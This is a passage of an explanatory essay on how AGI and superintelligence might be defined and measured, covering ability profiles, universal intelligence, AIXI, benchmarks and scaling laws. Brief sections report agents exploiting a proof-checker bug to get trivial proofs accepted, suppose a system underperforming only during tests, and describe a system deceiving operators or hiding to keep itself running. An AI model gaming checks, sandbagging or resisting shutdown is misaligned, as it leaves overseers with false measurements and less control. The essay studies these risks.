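| Long-term memory | 20 | 100 |
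| Average | 124 | 204 |
| Minimum | 20 | 100 |

If "general" means an average of at least 100, the system became general more than a year ago, although it can barely remember anything. If every ability must reach 100, the system will not be general for another four years, when its memory reaches that level. By then it will be well past the best human in mathematics, programming and writing.

The two ways of scoring also give different dates for superintelligence. If the bar is 200, just above the best human, the average reaches it in 3.8 years and the minimum in nine. So with the same test results, a person who goes by the average would call the system superintelligent about ten weeks before a person who goes by the minimum would call it general.

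The steady rate of 20 points a year is invented, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. If developers improved only planning and memory, then when those two reached 100, the system would still have 200 in mathematics, level with the best human, and 180 in programming. It would have to get worse at both to become a general AI with merely average abilities. This is why Genewein and colleagues expect the first general AI to be superhuman at many tasks. If every ability has to reach the human level, there may therefore never be a period in which AI is simply "as good as a person".

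Hendrycks and colleagues publish capped averages, in which no domain can earn more than ten points. Capping each ability in the example at 100 would turn today's scores into 100, 100, 100, 60 and 20, for an average of 76. Superhuman mathematics can't make up for the missing memory, and the average reaches 100 only when the weakest ability does. A system therefore becomes general at the same point under the capped average as under the minimum, but the two measures differ on how close it is before then. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent while having a kind of amnesia, unable to store any memories, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

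Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise between the average and the minimum. The method uses the generalised mean of the *n* scores *s*:

((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more, and at minus infinity only the lowest score matters. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4's score drops from 27 per cent to 7, and GPT-5's from 58 (Fourati's figure for the ordinary average) to 24.

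The lower figures probably give a better sense of how much was missing, but their exact values mean little. When *p* is zero or less, a single zero makes the whole result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Unlike the full profile, the result then depends on the size of that number. GPT-5's result at *p* = 0 is 16 per cent, but it would be 4 per cent if the number were a million times smaller, with no change in GPT-5 itself.

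Even the minimum depends on what counts as having an ability. A model with no lasting memory can write notes to a file and read them later, or reread a very long record of its work each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that rereading long records fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accepts these workarounds. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he calls the way memory works a detail and says that written notes have gone "unreasonably far".

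On a definition based on performance, Brockman is right in principle, because a forgetful person who relies on a diary can still run a household. But the notes have to work. A job that lasts for months, such as organising a conference, would test whether the system can still retrieve in June what it promised the caterers in February.

### The profile in late 2026

Current systems' abilities are still uneven. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) estimated several systems' abilities on eight dimensions. The systems differed in overall level but had similar strengths and weaknesses. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. If stronger systems keep this pattern, raising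 the overall level won't by itself remove the weaknesses. However, the two highest scorers were Gemini 3 models, and Google has since released Gemini 4.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), this means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security holes in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. No earlier OpenAI model had triggered the stricter safeguards that come with this rating.

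A model can also have broad knowledge but be poor at detecting gaps in it. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 nine out of ten for general knowledge but zero for avoiding invented facts. If a model answered 70 out of 100 questions correctly, gave confident wrong answers to 18 and responded "I don't know" to 12, the 18 confident errors would make it risky to use for work such as bookkeeping.

Users can trust a model's answers more when it guesses less, but the model doesn't necessarily know more, because one that declined every question would never give a wrong answer. Burnell and colleagues count knowing the limits of what one knows as part of metacognition, and Morris and colleagues consider knowing when to ask for help essential to generality.

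A system can also be uneven within a single ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly, then confidently give a wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. A score of 90 per cent for contract law could mean that a system makes small slips everywhere, or that it is flawless except on leases. A law firm could plan around the weakness on leases if it knew about it, but it usually doesn't.

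### OpenAI's "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. When asked whether it could herald AGI, Brockman replied, "I think it might be about this model", according to International Business Times. He was vaguer in the Stratechery interview, recorded before the announcement. He said that OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment that everybody would recognise, but that it "hasn't played out like that at all" and people have their own definitions.

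The responses Musser collected support him. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that general AI arrived years ago, with the first large language models. They were "barely articulate", in Musser's words, but people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. On this view, an early chatbot counts as general AI because of its breadth, even though it was bad at most things. A pocket calculator doesn't count, because its superhuman ability is narrow. Agüera y Arcas thinks that many people who say "AGI" today really mean superintelligence.

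Morris and colleagues had already replied to an earlier version of this argument. They agree that generality is crucial but think it needs a minimum standard of performance, since a model that attempts mathematics and often gets it wrong isn't yet general in a useful sense. They accommodate both views in their grid by classifying such a model as "Emerging AGI".

Goertzel has been using Astra and reports that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and he finds that it lacks a creative spark. This is a fair argument against calling Astra superintelligent, at least for one user's work, but a weak argument against calling it general AI. Goertzel is an accomplished researcher, so a system that can do his work faster than he can is well ahead of the median human at that work.

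Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how the models learn. He says a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet, and would learn better than people do from far less. This standard would exclude every current model, however good its work. Most definitions of general AI don't depend on how a system acquired its abilities, and an employer who needs a contract translated has no reason to care how much the translator has read. Bach's objection matters more when a task is new and little has been written about it.

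OpenAI's claim is true on some definitions and unproven on others. Astra easily has the breadth that Agüera y Arcas asks for. Nobody has published a score for Astra on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues. To meet the definition in OpenAI's own charter, it would have to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI hasn't shown that it does, so the word "might" in its claim is reasonable.

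### One dangerous ability is enough

The "Critical" rating that OpenAI gave Astra for cybersecurity doesn't depend on whether the model is general. A program that locks a hospital's records does the same harm even if it has a poor memory or guesses at history questions.

Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after general AI. One could design and carry out complex attacks on power grids and banks. Another could engineer and produce a new virus capable of causing a pandemic. The order in which abilities arrive also matters. Morris and colleagues warn that strong chemical engineering and weak ethical reasoning may be a dangerous combination in a system. Such combinations are likely when a system's abilities are uneven.

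Safety rules that apply only once a system is "general" or "superintelligent" could come too late. If general AI requires every ability to reach the human level, the strongest abilities will pass that level before the weakest reach it, possibly years before. Tying rules to particular abilities, as OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold does, makes more sense.

Generality still changes the kind of danger. A program that is excellent at breaking into computers but can do little else needs a person to choose the target and collect the ransom, and the police can look for that person. Morris and colleagues expect the risks from narrow systems, and from general ones below the "Expert" level, to come mostly from human actions. They associate the most extreme risks with the top two rows of the grid, where a system might deceive its operators to achieve a badly specified goal. To keep itself running against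 people's wishes, a system would probably need many abilities at once, such as earning money, renting computers, hiding, and noticing when someone had found it.

### Are humans general?

All of these definitions take the human mind as their example of generality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mistake. Its co-authors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks. They argue that evolution made people good at what helped them survive, such as walking, seeing and planning, and that we think of ourselves as general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

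Their best example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever but plays far worse than a program that runs on an ordinary computer. They argue that all humans are bad at chess, though Carlsen is much better than the rest of us. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that humans are competent at a narrow range of natural and cultural tasks, and that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ so much.

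Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that an earlier statement of the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could represent. They claimed that a brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

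That answer is correct, but it doesn't undermine most definitions of general AI, in which "general" means broad compared with the alternatives. A general practitioner can't do brain surgery, but the term still usefully distinguishes her from a dentist. Similarly, a person's abilities are far broader than Stockfish's. The "Levels of AGI" grid and the ten-domain test require only human breadth, not the ability to solve every possible problem.

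Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method is best for every problem. They argue that with limited resources a specialist will beat a generalist, so we should not expect one system to be the best at both protein folding and laundry. AlphaFold's success supports their argument. But the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, such as predicting coin tosses. The tasks people care about have a lot in common. Someone who learns to read, for example, can then study law, cookery and engine repair. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, so a generalist's disadvantage has to be measured for each task.

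Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI, is a proposed replacement for the concept of general AI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't do. It is measured by how quickly it learns new skills, which is a good measure that the other definitions give too little weight. If a system knows nothing about Hungarian tax law on Monday but is better than any Hungarian accountant by Friday, its initial lack of knowledge hardly matters.

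Defenders of generality can reply that SAI brings back most of what it was meant to replace. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition because testing it would take an ever-growing list of tasks. But showing that a system can learn to beat humans at any human task takes a list just as long, plus time for the system to learn each task. Learning speed isn't enough by itself, because a system might learn every task in an hour and stay mediocre at all of them. The SAI definition also leaves "useful" open, as its proposers admit.

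SAI is also a much higher bar than general AI. If one copy of an SAI system specialised in each human occupation, every copy would be better than any person in its field. If a collection of copies can count as one system, as Genewein and colleagues allow, together the copies would come close to superintelligence under most definitions in use. They would fall short only where a definition requires a larger margin or a comparison with whole organisations.

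## Measuring intelligence above the human level

Showing that a system is far above the best humans requires a scale that extends beyond human performance. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse showed that the choice of scale matters a great deal. Researchers have proposed a mathematical score that covers every task a computer could represent, and practical tests that can keep getting harder.

### A score over every computable task

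Legg and Hutter (2007) set out the best-known mathematical scale, the universal intelligence score, in *Universal Intelligence*. They reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and summarized them as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An environment is anything that responds to what an agent does, such as a board game, a maze or a job. On each turn the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In the "Two Coins Game", for example, a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, a player who notices can do better by changing the guess.

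The score adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The sum (Σ) runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight in the sum.

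There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. One reason to doubt it is that a rule that works for choosing between explanations may not work for deciding how much each task should count. Treating a patient matters more than winning a coin game, but it counts for far less in the score because it takes a far longer program to describe.

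The table shows how the sum works for the coin game, chess and a playground slide, another environment that Legg and Hutter describe. An agent at the bottom of the slide can rest for a tiny reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it can then slide down for sixteen times the reward it would have received for resting on that turn. The program lengths and rewards in the table are invented.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Simple learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
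|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Slide | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The learner scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.278, and the chess program scores 0.2/4 + 0.1/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.094. The learner's score is almost three times as high, although it plays chess badly. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

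Real environments need much longer programs. An environment whose program is 300 bits long has a weight of less than 10⁻⁹⁰, so mastering it alone adds almost nothing to the score. Nobody has yet placed humans on the scale, which is meant to extend beyond human intelligence, and Legg and Hutter don't know where people would fall. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing signals from the senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score nearly as well as people do.

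### AIXI, the highest scorer

AIXI, which Hutter first described in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives each one the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it raises the weights of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. It then works through the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI tries unfamiliar actions when it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later, so it needs no separate rule for exploring.

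AIXI does best on average, but not necessarily in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and hands over each one if the player says yes, but shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. Any sensible player will soon say yes every time and be shot, while a less intelligent player who happens to say no to the thirteenth note survives.

Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. Finding K requires showing that no shorter program describes the environment. Some shorter programs never finish running, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are just slow. Even if K were known, there would be far too many possible futures to work through. Some programs approximate AIXI and improve with more computation, but Genewein and colleagues warn that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation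 for steady gains.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition can be useful even if nobody can apply it exactly. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern. They test for as many as they can and accept that they may have missed one.

### Who chooses the programming language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the universal intelligence score needs a "reference machine", which is in effect a choice of programming language. Switching machines can lengthen the shortest program for an environment by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines. An environment's weight halves with each added bit, so a ten-bit translator can change the weight by a factor of about 1,000.

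If the reference machine in the example had the rules of chess built in, chess would take 1 bit, the coin game 4 and the slide 5, so the weights would become 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32. The chess program would then score 0.516 and the learner 0.119, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent plays any differently.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Hutter thus co-authored both the score and the main objection to it. They take whatever action AIXI would choose first and describe an environment where that action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other action leads to full reward for ever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at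 least 0.999. They also show that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Those machines are obviously rigged, so a natural reply is to use a sensible one. Legg and Hutter had already suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and they expected that switching between these would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. This is plausible, but they didn't prove it, and nobody has found a satisfactory way to pick out the natural machines. Markus Müller tried letting the machines simulate one another, with shorter translators more likely, but found that the share of the time each machine gets never converges.

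Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. Someone would still have to choose the standard, and short translators don't guarantee a sensible machine. One of Leike and Hutter's rigged machines needs only a ten-bit translator to run the standard machine, yet it makes AIXI copy any chosen computable agent for as long as the expected reward from copying stays above 0.001. It does this by heavily weighting an environment in which reward stops permanently once AIXI departs from that agent's behaviour.

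Leike and Hutter prove that, if all computable environments count, no agent can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards what one does and punishes what the other does. A superintelligence therefore can't outrank people on every machine by doing at least as well as they do in every environment.

The best solution is probably to stop scoring systems across all computable environments. Genewein and colleagues suggest favouring tasks that interest humans, which would leave little weight for an environment that punishes one particular opening move. A system that was much better than people at medicine, law and engineering would then rank above them on almost any reasonable weighting. But people would be choosing the tasks again, which the universal score was supposed to avoid.

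### Why the score marks no line

Genewein and colleagues use the score to picture intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at the far end. Leike and Hutter show that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Their version of the score gives less weight to distant rewards, so a program could do this by storing enough of AIXI's early moves in a table. On the rigged machine described above, no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999, but that gap reflects only the agent's first move, not its intelligence.

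A scale like this can rank systems, but it doesn't show where superintelligence begins. That threshold has to come from outside the scale, for example from what tens of thousands of experts can do.

A single score also hides uneven abilities, just as an average of test results does. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls any one-dimensional measure a poor proxy for the variety of human competence.

### Ratings from head-to-head play

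Chess has a practical scale that already extends well past humans. The Elo system gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and a player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)).

In round figures, the best human is rated 2,850 and a top chess engine 3,650. The gap is 800 points, so the human's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10²), or 1/101. In 101 games, the human could expect one point, perhaps from two draws, and the engine 100. The engine is clearly stronger, but the exact gap is uncertain because top engines play mostly against each other and have their own rating lists.

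Ratings work above the human level because the rules decide who won, so nobody has to understand the engine's moves. The scale also extends beyond today's engines. An engine that beat today's best as heavily as today's best beats humans would have a rating of 4,450. Ratings can also make definitions of superintelligence much clearer by replacing adverbs such as "far". A lead of 400 points means an expected score of 10/11, or 91 per cent, although someone still has to decide that 400 is enough.

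Ratings have limits even in games. Two engines that never lost would draw every game against each other, so those games could not show which was better at chess. A single rating per player also can't represent a case where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

The larger difficulty is that most work isn't a contest with fixed rules. Two teachers can't play each other, so somebody has to judge their lessons. Legg and Hutter discuss the Turing Ratio, a proposal by Masum and colleagues to rate AI systems through paired comparisons on a broad range of tasks. Masum and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which tasks to include or how much each should count.

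### Exams, and answers that a machine can check

People write both the questions and the answer key for an exam. Suppose the best living historian gets 95 out of 100 on a history exam and an AI system gets 100. A system that knew ten times as much history would also get 100. If the answer key contained two mistakes, the better system might lose two marks for correct answers. The examiners could set harder questions, but only ones that somebody can already answer.

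Calling a model "superhuman" on a benchmark can mean little. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that models get this label by beating average human accuracy, and that they have done so on so many benchmarks that some researchers worry about running out of difficult tasks.

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 research projects from 11 scientific fields as a measure of progress towards superintelligence. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours on it, or more than 500 hours per project. Each project comes in several versions, including one that gives the full method, one that only names it, and one that gives just the goal and the data. Average scores were nearly half lower when systems were given no method than when they were given the full one, so the test is a good measure of how much systems depend on human guidance.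 But because experts also prepared the reference solutions and the scoring programs, full marks would show only that a system could do those projects properly without help, not how far beyond the experts it could go.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Few people can work out in their heads which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. A tester can make the number hundreds of digits long without making the check difficult. Computers can also check formal proofs, test whether a program runs faster, or try a break-in method to see whether it works. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that found faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) and nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system.

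When a solution can be checked automatically, nobody has to know the answer in advance or understand how the system found it, so these tests can go well beyond human ability. However, a checker covers only the criteria it was built to test. A simulation can show that a bridge will carry its load, but not whether the town needs a bridge there. Diplomacy, teaching and nursing have no automatic checker. The clearest evidence of superhuman ability will therefore come from mathematics, programming and similar fields, even if a system is just as far ahead in other fields.

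### Tests meant to go past humans

Legg and Hutter suggested turning their definition into a test by having a computer generate environments at random. The tester would run the agent in each one and give more weight to those with shorter programs. Because K can't be computed, they proposed a substitute such as Levin complexity, which accounts for a program's running time as well as its length.

Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already used Levin complexity to grade letter puzzles. The sequence a, d, g, j has complexity 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12. It alternates between letters that run backwards through the alphabet and letters that jump forward by two, so the next letter is g. People's results on the test seemed reasonable.

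A computer could generate puzzles of complexity 50, far too hard for people, but a high score on them wouldn't necessarily show much intelligence. A program that tried every possible rule, starting with the simplest, would need roughly 2⁵⁰ steps to solve one, or about a second at a thousand trillion steps per second. It would beat every human at the puzzles and be useless for anything else. Legg and Hutter make the same objection to giving machines ordinary IQ tests, where a bundle of specialised algorithms might get a respectable score. They also criticise the C-Test for being passive, because a solver's answers, unlike a doctor's decisions, don't affect what happens next.

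Compression tests measure how well a program predicts text, because a program that predicts the next character well needs few bits to record the actual one. Perplexity measures the same kind of performance in another unit. When Legg and Hutter wrote, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people's predictions corresponded to about 1 bit. For 100 million characters, those rates give 18.75 and 12.5 megabytes. The test can show that a machine has beaten the human figure without any examiner, and the result is exact. But nobody knows the lowest possible figure, and Legg and Hutter doubt that a powerful compressor would easily become a general intelligence.

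Genewein and colleagues describe SuperARC as an extension of ARC, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. It automatically generates tasks at chosen levels of Kolmogorov complexity and tests how well a system can compress and predict patterns. They think tests like this could keep working far above the human level, because people would not have to invent harder puzzles. This is an advantage over exams. But any such test can only estimate Kolmogorov complexity, and finding patterns is only one ability. A system could score very well and still lack the abilities needed for other work, such as running a hospital.

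In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) tries to measure practical work instead. The scale runs from fixed automation at level 0 to full general AI at level 4 and superintelligence at level 5. Testers score a system on ten abilities and properties, including planning, memory, coordination and economic output. They combine the scores with a geometric mean, so a zero on any one of them, such as memory, makes the total zero. The scale also requires some easily neglected checks. For example, if a system appears to have improved by finding a new tool, testers remove the tool to see whether the improvement disappears.

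But the combined score stops rising at about the level of human experts. Each ability is scored from 0 to 1, and a 1 can correspond to the performance of an expert team. If such a team has a raw score of 80 for planning, a system with a raw score of 80 and one with 800 both get a 1.

Level 5 therefore adds a direct comparison with groups of experts. The system has to beat them in every family of tasks by a set number of standard errors, for example two. A standard error measures how uncertain an average is, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Suppose a system leads the experts by one percentage point on average, and the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of ten points. With 25 tasks, the standard error is two points, so the system fails. With 400 tasks, it is half a point, so the system passes. Passing means testers can be confident that the system is ahead, but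 its lead may be very small. Level 5's other requirements, such as continued self-improvement, don't set a minimum lead either.

Chojecki also proves that, under certain assumptions, a level 3 system, or "baby AGI", will reach level 5 after using a finite amount of resources. One assumption is that until the system is superhuman, its margin over the experts grows by at least a fixed amount for each unit of resources. For example, if it starts 12 points short of the required margin and gains at least 0.1 points per unit, it will reach that margin within 120 units. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the gains will be steady.

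### The Evaluation Problem

Genewein and colleagues call the difficulty of testing general intelligence above the human level the "Evaluation Problem". The tests would have to give frequent, precise feedback and help keep systems safe. They would also have to be quick to produce, because AI systems are outgrowing benchmarks faster and faster. Genewein and colleagues list the problem among the obstacles that could slow progress from general AI to superintelligence. Developers use test scores to decide which changes to keep, so improvements may stop if the scores are no longer informative.

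Meeting all of these requirements at once is hard. Scientific discovery is general and has no obvious ceiling, but results come slowly. If one system makes three important discoveries in a year and another makes five, the difference may be luck. Generated puzzles can give thousands of results an hour, but nobody knows how to choose a finite set that measures intelligence in general. Genewein and colleagues also suggest contests between AI systems, and pairs in which one system sets problems for the other. Both could keep the difficulty rising without human question-writers, but the problems would still need answers that a person or machine could check.

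Capable systems also find flaws in the tests. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. When the agents struggled, one found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick. Anyone who looked only at the number of accepted proofs would have thought the group had become much better at mathematics.

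Some of the agents objected to the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish cheats or call in the experimenters. AI referees might therefore help where people can't follow the work. But Genewein and colleagues add that the referees would have to resist persuasion and avoid colluding, and people would also need a way to test whether they do.

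A test result also depends on whether the system uses its full abilities. A system that held back only during tests could score below the threshold for superintelligence when its real abilities were above it. Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence an agent never used would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". That is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a system that uses its intelligence outside tests.

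## How compute and data become capability

Developers can forecast a model's loss, the average error of its predictions, fairly well from the amounts of compute and data they plan to use in training. Those amounts are a much poorer guide to what the model will be able to do.

### Predicting the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fitted one formula to the final losses:

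*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what a novelist will name the next character. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited training data. Researchers call a fitted formula like this a scaling law.

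Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on model size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had used about as much compute, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

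The advice was sound, but the published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the 2022 team confirmed. The old constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla itself used.

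| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. The next table compares it with some larger training runs.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
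|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |
| 10 times the compute, split evenly | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 |
| 10 times, mostly on size | 1.4 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 1.943 |
| 10 times, mostly on data | 35 billion | 28 trillion | 1.946 |
| 100 times, split evenly | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times, split evenly | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 |

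Ten times the compute, split evenly between model size and training text, lowers the loss by 0.053. Making the model 20 times as large but halving the text lowers it by only 0.031, about two fifths less. Using most of the extra compute on data is slightly worse still, but it can make commercial sense, because a model with 35 billion parameters costs about a sixth as much to run as one with 221 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train some small models far past 20 tokens per parameter for this reason.

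Increasing compute brings diminishing returns. No amount of compute lowers the loss below 1.817, and each tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss above that floor. Three increases in a row therefore lower the loss by 0.053, then 0.035, then 0.023. A model that reached the floor would have to predict everything in the text that anyone could predict, including the results of long calculations, so the floor isn't a limit on intelligence.

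The floor is also uncertain. The old constants put it at 1.69, and the corrected figure has a standard error of 0.03, which is about a fifth of Chinchilla's avoidable loss. The old and new constants give losses for Chinchilla itself that differ by 0.05, as much as the reduction the formula predicts from ten times the compute. Forecasts become less reliable further from the data used to fit the formula. In one test in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the range of the fitted runs as inside it.

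### Effective compute

Better methods also improve a model without more compute. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the actual compute by the gain in efficiency. If a new method needs only a third of the compute to match an old one, 10²⁴ FLOP used with the new method count as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They estimate that each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, investment by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

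The research group Epoch AI publishes more recent figures for hardware and spending in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Its best guess for software comes from its essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

| Growth per year | Genewein and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times | 1.49 times |
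| Spending | 2.5 times | 3.5 times |
| Algorithms and data | 3 times | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| Product | About 10 times | About 50 times (10 to 260) |

The hardware figure is the most certain of the three, although progress comes in spurts. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

The spending figure in the table, 3.5, is the yearly growth in the cost of training a leading model. Together with better chips, this increased spending has allowed training compute to grow about fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval is 4 to 6). Total spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But the combined computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024.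 The largest training runs can outgrow the supply of chips only if they use a larger share of the chips or run for longer. Their length has been growing about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that leading developers will reach that length around 2027.

The efficiency of algorithms is by far the most uncertain factor. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that it improves by a factor of 2 to 6 a year, while the estimates Epoch AI collected range from 1.1 to 300. They differ partly because researchers measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed and finds a factor of 1.6 a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligence, looks for the least compute any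 model has needed to reach a given score. That method also counts gains from better data and from imitating stronger models.

Small differences in a yearly growth rate compound into large ones over a decade. If Genewein and colleagues had used a yearly factor of 1.6 for algorithms instead of 3, effective compute would grow sixfold a year and 60 million-fold in ten years, instead of ten billion-fold.

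Multiplying the three factors also assumes that they are independent, and they probably aren't. An earlier study credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by removing innovations from small models one at a time. Most of the innovations each saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older type of network, but a model with all the innovations was only 7.9 times as efficient.

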